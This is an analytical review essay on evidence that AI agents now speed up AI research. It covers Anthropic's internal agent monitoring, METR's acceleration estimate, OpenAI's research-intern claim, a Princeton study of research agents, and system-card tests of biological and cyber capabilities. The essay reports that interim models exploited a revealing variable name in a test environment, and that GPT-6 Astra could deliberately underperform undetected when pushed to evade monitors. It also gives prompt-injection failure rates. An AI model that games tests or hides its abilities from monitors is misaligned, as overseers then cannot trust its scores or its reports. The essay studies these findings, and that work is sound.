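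The definition of AL4 relies on human supervision, and Anthropic also published some figures on that. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at a time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed, or over 20,000. A second automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review, but people saw only about 50 of them. Software does most of the monitoring, though the researchers who start the agents presumably read some of their work too.

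Anthropic also disclosed how it divided its computing power in one week of July. Safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven research. Agents therefore used about twice as large a share of the computing power in safety research as in the company's research overall. One week is a small sample, and computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, as Anthropic says. Still, the company may have handed a larger share of its safety research to AI than of its other research.

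Outsiders cannot yet check the index. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own staff's. Anthropic's redactions limit how useful METR's autumn review is to the public.

### How well the models do the work

Anthropic tests the quality of Claude's work in several ways, and the results depend heavily on who judges them. In one test, it sorts Claude Code sessions into four kinds, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems, where the engineer is not sure what the answer will look like. A Claude model then judges whether the agent clearly succeeded without needing correction. On open-ended problems, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

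In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little guidance. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. It took about two hours to do work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days.

The 76% may be too high, because users do not correct mistakes they do not notice, and the Claude judge may not notice them either. Engineers also choose what to hand over, so the success rate can change even if the model does not. It could rise if they learn which problems Claude handles badly and keep those for themselves, or fall if they become bolder and give it harder problems. The crash was open-ended only in the sense that the engineer did not know its cause. Once Claude had a fix, anyone could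 see whether the jobs still crashed, a kind of check that much research lacks.

Anthropic's training-code test has a clearer scoring rule. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it, and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, and that nobody should expect the same gain in real training. The improvement from one model to the next is real evidence of progress, but only at optimising something when someone else has chosen the goal and the measure.

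Anthropic tested whether Claude could also choose what to do next. It found 129 moments in research sessions from January to March 2026 when the researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, was judged to have chosen better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%.

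The models probably did improve, but it is hard to say by how much, because with 129 moments, chance alone could move each percentage by about eight points in either direction. The bigger problem is that Anthropic picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement, so even a mediocre suggestion had a good chance of winning. As a check, the company ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

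We can combine the two results to see what they imply. Let *f* be the fraction of research decisions that resemble the first group, and assume that Mythos Preview would win 20% of the others. Its overall rate of winning is then

0.64 × f + 0.20 × (1 − f)

This exceeds one half only if *f* is greater than about 0.68, so the judge would usually prefer the model only if researchers made a poor choice more than two thirds of the time. Anthropic calls the result an early signal that models are improving, which is about as much as the result can support. The company does not claim that Claude has better judgement than its staff.

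The most ambitious test gave agents a whole research project. The question was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The project had a natural scale. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did by itself, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did when it learned from correct answers. The score was

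share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Claude-powered agents recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed the experiments, and shared findings with each other. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the two people worked about a tenth as long, so the comparison does not show that an agent achieves more per hour. But the agents cost less than $23 an hour, and a company can easily start more of them.

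The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. This is a serious limitation, because such research aims to find methods that work on the models people use. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. As in the training-code test, the agents could try an idea, look at the score, and try another. This is useful, but it could lead them to methods that work only in that particular experiment.

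OpenAI's evidence comes from its researchers' daily work. The company used an agent to classify tasks by how long they would take a person and whether they succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had required at least one human intervention. Anthropic's session measure counts a success only if the agent needed no correction, so it would probably count many of OpenAI's successes as failures. Comparing the two companies' success rates therefore makes little sense.

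### OpenAI's "research intern"

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, it announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

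OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, and took the measurements. Fortune (2026) qualified the claim as "according to its own metrics". OpenAI does not seem to have loosened the definition at the last moment, since Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, had already described the intern in March as a system for tasks that would take a person a few days.

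Almost nothing could have shown the claim to be false, because the definition does not specify how often the system must succeed, how much direction a person may give, or who decides whether a task is well defined. A system might qualify whether it completed one task in five with a researcher correcting it every hour, or nearly all of them after a single instruction.

OpenAI's figure on interventions also covers only tasks of at most one working day, while its definition mentions tasks of a few days. Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to make a mistake and then build on it. If people had to step in on most of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, they probably did so even more often on longer ones. Frequent intervention is compatible with the definition, since an intern works under direction, but it means we can infer little from the milestone about how much of a researcher's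 time the system saves.

OpenAI could make a more informative claim by naming a set of tasks in advance, stating the required success rate, limiting the number of interventions, and having someone outside the company grade the results. It could do this without revealing its most valuable methods, perhaps by using research questions it has already answered and no longer needs to keep secret.

### Outside researchers try a whole project

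In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a group led by researchers at Princeton University (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test, with a harder task than OpenAI's intern has to do. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would a submission to NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences.

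One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to one kind of tabular model has shifted beyond what the model can handle. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, they had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, GPUs for experiments, and full web access. People stepped in only to fix a software fault, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable final draft.

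The authors rejected both papers. The graders gave the personas paper a 2 and the paper on data shifts a 1, on a scale from 1 to 6. They complained about badly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and writing so dense that they struggled to work out what the agents had done. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called the experiments "bizarre".

The agents did not fail for lack of technical skill. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The graders also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches.

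The agents went wrong in deciding what to do with those ideas. In the personas project, the agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods, but it tried one, saw some encouraging results, and stopped exploring after five hours. In the other project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, based on small experiments. It then wrote a paper arguing that no method of this kind could work, which the grader called "a huge leap".

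Both agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the weaknesses that the human graders later found. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. They could have afforded to start again, since both had more than half of their budget for model use left at the end.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, the company's own software for running agents, in case their setup had held Claude back. Unlike Claude, this agent spent its money too quickly, using up its $3,000 in just over two days. It found better data than Claude had, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new.

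The study has obvious weaknesses, most of which Kirgis and colleagues discuss. It covers only two questions. The graders were coauthors of the study, knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon, and they chose the questions and interpreted the logs. For these reasons, I would not put much weight on the exact scores, but the agents' own reviewer had also rejected the papers.

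These results do not refute OpenAI's claim, because an intern has a supervisor, and a supervisor would have told the agent early on that its experiment was too small. Kirgis and colleagues left the agents to work on an open question alone, which is closer to what OpenAI hopes to achieve by 2028. The study does suggest that the human interventions in OpenAI's data might keep agents from giving up on good ideas too early. If agents can do the engineering but need that help, the few minutes a researcher spends redirecting them may be the most important part of the work.

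The study is harder to reconcile with some of Anthropic's language. Anthropic described its project on weak supervisors as the first demonstration of Claude running an "open-ended research project end to end". Kirgis and colleagues list the same project among tasks that a computer can score automatically. Both descriptions are defensible, because the agents were free to choose their methods but always had a score to measure their progress. In the Princeton group's test, agents had no such score and had to judge for themselves whether an idea was worth pursuing.

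How much this matters depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that great insights are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. If so, models could take over most of the work without becoming good at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on such research. But incremental work also involves small decisions about which result to trust or when to abandon an approach, and their agents made these decisions badly.

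Newer models may do better, and the group plans to repeat the test with several of them. It could not test Anthropic's strongest model in the first round because Anthropic had limited what the public version, Claude Fable 5, could do in frontier AI research. The limit may be a sensible precaution, but it also means that outsiders checking Anthropic's claims about Claude's research ability have to use a weaker model than the company's own researchers do.

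## What do system cards say the models can do, and how firm are the claims?

A system card is usually the most detailed public account of a new model's abilities. In it, the developer reports test results, compares some of them with thresholds in its safety policy, describes its safeguards, includes any outside testers' findings, and assesses the risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has more than 190 pages. About 40 cover general benchmarks and another 40 cover the model's behaviour, but only about half a page explains how Anthropic trained it.

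A system card is generally better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't. A successful test, such as breaking into a browser, shows that the model can do that task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or different tools.

### Claude Opus 5 and weapons

Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. The Opus 5 card begins with the tests that the company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training. Developers also test "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question scores badly on it even if it could have answered correctly.

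The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, obtain and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but does not claim to have shown that it has, writing that this is hard to determine with full confidence. It does so because Opus 5 is broadly more capable than older models, such as Sonnet 4.6, that the company had already treated this way as a precaution. The classification is therefore not evidence that Opus 5 could help a science graduate make a weapon. It also makes little practical difference, since Anthropic applies the safeguards either way. These include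 classifiers that check conversations in real time and security against theft of the model.

Anthropic did decide that Opus 5 falls short of CB-2, again largely by comparing it with another model, Claude Mythos 5. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this field. It had already judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2. If that judgment was wrong, the one about Opus 5 could easily be wrong too. Anthropic may also skip its most laborious studies, such as trials of how much a model helps real people, for models that do not advance the frontier, so the verdicts on several models can depend on studies of just one.

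### GPT-6 Astra and biology

OpenAI's safety policy places a novice working with a known pathogen at its High level and an expert working on a new one at its Critical level. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares each test result with an "indicative threshold", a score that informs OpenAI's judgement but does not settle it.

| Test | Level | Astra's score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
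| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | High | 41%; 45% adjusted for refusals | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | High | 63%; 90% adjusted | 80% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | High | 48%; 63% adjusted | 36% |
| Predicting how well variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble | Critical | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | Critical | 0.40 | 0.60 |
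| Predicting which animal cells bat coronaviruses can enter | Critical | 0.42; 0.45 for a helpful-only version | 0.75 |
| Predicting mutations in evolving bacterial viruses (lower is better) | Critical | 13.1; 12.6 for a helpful-only version | 9.4 |

The three High tests give conflicting results, and one result depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. On the test of hands-on knowledge, Astra answered 38 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. OpenAI reached 90% by also counting 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers as correct, which assumes the model knew every answer it withheld.

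SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, leaves refused questions out instead. By that method, the score would be 38 out of 44, or 86%. Either adjustment puts Astra above the threshold here, but the card adjusts some scores one way and some the other, so they are not directly comparable.

OpenAI set the threshold for unpublished protocols at the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, which is roughly the score of the third best. Another dozen experts could easily have produced a different threshold. Astra exceeded the threshold on two tests. OpenAI thinks both may be near saturation, the point at which better models no longer score much higher, and it may retire them.

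Astra stayed below all four Critical thresholds. On the gene-therapy virus and coronavirus tests, it did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI admits that suitable thresholds are hard to set, and it consulted 14 outside experts on three of them. The tests are also only proxies. The coronavirus test, for example, measures how well a model can work out what existing viruses can do, which is less dangerous than designing a new one.

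A test that OpenAI has since retired shows how hard a low score can be to interpret. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and OpenAI did not tell it that exactly one would. Some interim models inferred this from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true". Astra itself scored 0%. Picking one protein at random each time should have scored about 20%, so the result probably reflects how Astra answered more than its ability to identify the right protein.

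### Three claims about cybersecurity

A company can treat a model as above a threshold without having found that it is. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, and the company applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the level above High. This was a statement about the limits of its testing, and a company could honestly make it whether it put the chance that a model had crossed the threshold at 5% or 60%. OpenAI still acted on it, pausing work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules.

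On 1 September, OpenAI went further and classified Astra as Critical. It published the card and began releasing the model two days later. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's most direct evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. Its experts supervised the tests for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra had the source code, common debugging tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts then found that the tested browser lacked some of the public version's protections. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on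 an operating system, Astra took no more than 12 hours to gain privileges it should not have had.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

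These results are strong evidence that Astra can attack some well-protected software by itself. The public evidence is less clear on whether it can attack "many" hardened systems, as the threshold requires. OpenAI describes two successes in detail and withholds the products' names because the flaws may still be open to attack. Even the firmest of its three claims therefore involves judgement, and OpenAI accordingly writes that it "believes" Astra meets the threshold.

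The decision to release the model also depended on its safeguards. The company's leadership judged them sufficient with the help of an internal report, and the card contains only a summary of it. One published result concerns prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. In OpenAI's tests, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. But an attacker can try more than once. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of *n* would succeed is

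1 − 0.9979ⁿ

which is about 19% for 100 attempts and 88% for 1,000. OpenAI does not rely on the model's resistance alone. It also monitors Astra's actions and reasoning when the model uses tools, and intervenes if it detects severe misbehaviour.

### Newer cards, and late or missing ones

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026 and published a system card the same day. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI again reported a Critical level for cybersecurity and a High level for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the company's first released model at the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) now separates tests that inform a verdict from "additional informational assessments", which is useful because readers can see which results the company thinks matter for the threshold.

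Anthropic has published several more system cards since July. In the one for Opus 5.5, it estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, as Zvi noted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing some tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

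A card can also leave out the strongest version of a model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not GPT-5.4 Pro. Other companies have published cards late. In 2025, Google released the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after opening the model to the public as an experimental release. xAI launched Grok 4 that July but didn't publish a card until August. These cases are too old to show how either company documents its current models. Google's newest, Gemini Neon, came out in November 2026, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, described early feedback on it as remarkably positive. User feedback can suggest that a model is useful, but it can't replace tests of dangerous abilities. Meta's fall in the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that it has also become less open in general.

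### How the test setup changes a score

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and claims that it "saturates" the benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out the rules by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured Astra at 62.7% on its standard setup and 99.9% on a setup that used context management designed by OpenAI.

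Context management determines what a model can see of its earlier work. A long game may produce more text than the model can process at once, so the software around the model has to shorten or drop some of it. If the software drops something the model learned early on about the rules, the model may have to learn it again.

Both scores are genuine. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, which is how ARC Prize uses it. The score obtained with OpenAI's own software may be a better guide for customers who use that software. But OpenAI's claim that Astra saturates the benchmark is true only when the model runs with that software.

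The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had already found that such software matters. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models in a basic setup with the best agents others had built around models. On SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, the better software raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. The difference later shrank, but Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that it can still be large on other kinds of task.

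OpenAI also announced that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI warns in the card that this score may be too high because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but got in using another it recalled from 2024. OpenAI then made a new version of the test with flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and found two previously unknown flaws.

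Comparisons between companies are also uncertain because test conditions can differ. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 percentage points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model took part. If Fable scored about 50% on those 113, full marks on the other nine would have raised its overall score by less than four points, which would have narrowed Astra's lead but not removed it. The two models also ran at different effort settings.

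Published scores can also change. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark 19 days after releasing the card because it had configured the test wrongly. It had already added a warning to the section on the model's behaviour that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings.

### What outside measurement adds

The UK institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, so it does not describe the newest ones. Models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about half by the time of the report. In 2025, the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks requiring more than ten years of human experience. It also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested.

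In one of its biology studies, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet. The ratio between the success rates would be smaller. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would imply that about 54% of the AI group did, or 2.7 times the rate. This kind of study comes closer to measuring the risk than a multiple-choice test does, because it measures what people achieve with the model's help.

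Readers cannot use the UK AI Security Institute's report to check a particular card, because the institute did not set out to compare particular models or developers. But it does test individual models, and developers include some of its findings in their cards. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 has sections on the institute's tests of cyberattacks and of the model's behaviour. OpenAI's card for Astra includes the institute's tests of the model's behaviour and of how well people can monitor its reasoning.

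In METR's more recent update, dated 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research and found that these abilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR (2026) had anticipated part of the measurement problem in January, when it wrote that even its revised set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do.

The obvious solution was to add longer tasks, as METR did, but timing people on them is expensive. Suppose METR wanted three people to attempt each of 20 tasks that take a month, or 160 hours, of full-time work. It would have to pay for

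3 × 20 × 160 = 9,600 hours

or nearly five years of one person's work. METR can estimate the times instead, as it did for its longest new tasks, but that makes its results less certain.

Open-ended tasks also take experts' time, because people usually have to grade them. METR's staff, for example, graded the evaluations that models designed. In another new task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reported that Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the Princeton study of AI research agents, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

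Most of the ability tests in the Astra card have answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning is easiest to use on such tasks. High results in a card may therefore overstate how well a model handles work that requires judgement.

Tests of dangerous abilities can also make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors noticing when OpenAI pushed the model to evade them. This does not show that Astra held back on the biology tests, and Anthropic found no sign of such behaviour when it monitored Opus 5 in internal use. But OpenAI relies partly on low scores to judge that Astra has not reached Critical in biology, and those scores are less reassuring if the model could hide its ability undetected.

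## How much faster does AI make the developers' research?

Uplift is how many times more a person gets done with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster models improve than in an earlier reference period. High uplift does not guarantee high acceleration. A researcher who writes code ten times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run. Part of a company's progress also comes from using more chips, which does not depend on how quickly its researchers work.

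Researchers can only guess their uplift, because they don't know how much they would have done in the same period without AI. Anyone with several years of scores for a company's models can estimate acceleration, because it compares two periods that both happened. Nearly all the published evidence on uplift or acceleration concerns Anthropic, which surveyed its own staff and let METR examine its data.

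### What staff report about themselves

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its researchers how much more they got done with AI, and the median answer was four times as much. By October, the average was about 12 times among staff using the most capable internal model, according to informal polls that METR cites. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. An older Anthropic system card, quoted in *wunan's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gave a median of two times and a mean of over three for heavy users.

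The rise from March to October doesn't show that uplift tripled, because the March figure is a median and the October figure an average. If five people answer 2, 3, 4, 6 and 45, their median is 4 and their average is 12, so one very high answer could account for the whole difference. The October polls were also very casual, with staff voting by emoji reaction on Slack (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

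METR has particular reason to distrust such answers. In early 2025 it ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and it decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI. The trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down on work they have just finished. It doesn't show whether Claude helps Anthropic's researchers now, because the tools of early 2025 are long out of date.

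METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools and mentions the new data in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR thought developers had probably become faster with AI by then, but it could no longer measure the gain reliably. Many developers did not want to work without AI, so they declined to take part or left out the tasks on which they expected it to help most, which probably made the measured effect too small. A similar trial at Anthropic would face the same difficulty.

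Surveys can also understate how useful AI is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence.

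Estimates of the uplift may also be too high if people count work they would otherwise have skipped as equal to other work. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* describes an August 2025 study in which Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. About 27% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would have done without it. Such tasks may be worth doing once they take little time, but staff had not thought them worth a day of their own time.

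### From one person's speed to a company's

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose that the factor of 12 from the polls applies only to the parts of research that AI helps with (*s* = 12). If, for illustration, those parts make up half of the work, the overall speedup S is about 1.8. If they make up 80%, S is 3.75. Doubling the overall speed requires a share of about 55%. If 20% of the work stayed as slow as before, even an infinitely fast AI could not speed up the whole job more than fivefold.

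The share *p* refers to time spent before AI arrived. A ten-hour project might involve eight hours of coding and two hours of thinking. If AI cuts the coding to 40 minutes, the project takes two hours and 40 minutes, and the researcher spends three quarters of that time thinking. Estimating *p* from how this researcher works today would give 25%, far below the correct figure of 80%.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but Anthropic's researchers apparently don't. One told METR that testing an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so some experiments never happened, and that staff now test many more ideas with AI's help. If extra experiments can partly replace careful thought, the law underestimates the speedup. Economists often model this kind of partial substitution with a Cobb-Douglas function, which here would give S = sᵖ, or about 3.5 for a share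 of one half and 7.3 for 80%. The choice of formula therefore affects the estimate about as much as the share does.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate uplift without surveys by applying several standard economic models to Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code (Kwa, 2026). In all of the models, researcher uplift from coding agents alone exceeds a factor of two, provided that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. That is a large assumption, since Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain. Kwa adds that some colleagues disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

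Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, from acceleration to uplift. She is also at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. A developer can improve its models by training them with more computing power or by finding better methods. Let *c* be the yearly progress from compute and *m* the yearly progress from methods, on a scale where the two add up. If *c* stays the same, doubling the total requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

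(2(m + c) − c) / m = 2 + c/m

This is 3 if compute and methods used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if methods contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes these matter about equally, again with a Cobb-Douglas function. Labour then has to grow by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of the required speedup. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses the uplift needed today is about 10. She finds this fits surprisingly well with the 12 from the polls.

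The fit depends on what staff meant by a 12-fold speedup. If they meant their whole job, Cotra's model implies that methods improve about 3.5 times as fast (the square root of 12). If compute used to provide half of all progress, the models would then improve about 2.2 times as fast. But if staff meant only the 80% of their work that AI helps with, their whole job speeds up 3.75 times by Amdahl's law, and the models would improve about 1.5 times as fast under the same assumption. Both estimates of model improvement would be lower if they accounted for new ideas getting harder to find.

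### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 instead approached the question by looking at how fast the models had improved. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people.

Anthropic gave METR many records besides test scores. Zvi quotes METR's list, which includes historical data on the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in many areas, headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances. METR also saw surveys of uplift by team, figures for spending on agents, and internal documents about autonomous research by AI. It held about 15 interviews with key staff, which covered topics agreed in advance and left out the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who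 specialise in measuring acceleration met with METR often and did some of the analysis. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR's main published result is about Anthropic's own capabilities index, the AECI. METR compared how steeply the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = slope after October 2025 / slope before

For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date on which most employees gained access. METR estimates that the newer slope is 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), another LessWrong post, puts the newer slope at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 for the older one. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer version of the result, that Anthropic made as much progress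 on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

METR's estimate is more uncertain than this interval suggests. Brinsa explains that it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The estimate also depends on how far apart the benchmark tasks are in difficulty. If the hardest tasks are further apart than the index assumes, recent models have improved more than their scores suggest. When METR varied this assumption, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that almost every version of the analysis still showed progress at about twice the old rate, so the lowest figure was probably an outlier.

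METR also formed an overall judgement, partly from evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The team did not fully agree, even after seeing the same internal data.

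METR's summary, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives reasons the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Rodriguez mentions mathematics, where the growth in AI's test scores has not sped up much even though it has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

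### A one-off jump or a steeper slope

As Zvi noted, the released models' scores alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos. For example, suppose the old trend was 15 points a year and Mythos Preview, which appeared about six months after October 2025, added five points beyond that trend. The table compares how much scores would have risen under three explanations.

| Months after October 2025 | Old trend | Old trend plus a five-point jump | 1.9 times the old slope |
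|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| 12 | 15 | 20 | 28.5 |

After six months, the scores predicted by a single jump and by a steeper slope differ by less than two points, which errors in the scores could easily hide. After 12 months, they differ by more than eight. Later models are therefore needed to distinguish the two explanations, and in the autumn of 2026 the most informative ones were unreleased. METR had data on three of these, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, in August to September, and in September to October, respectively. With these models included, a single jump is much harder to defend as an explanation of the scores.

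Both explanations could still be partly right. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off improvement. Rodriguez reports that Ord finds the acceleration falls to about 1.4 times once the trend line allows for this. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. Both analyses support METR's conclusion that progress has sped up, but their estimates of the lasting speedup are lower.

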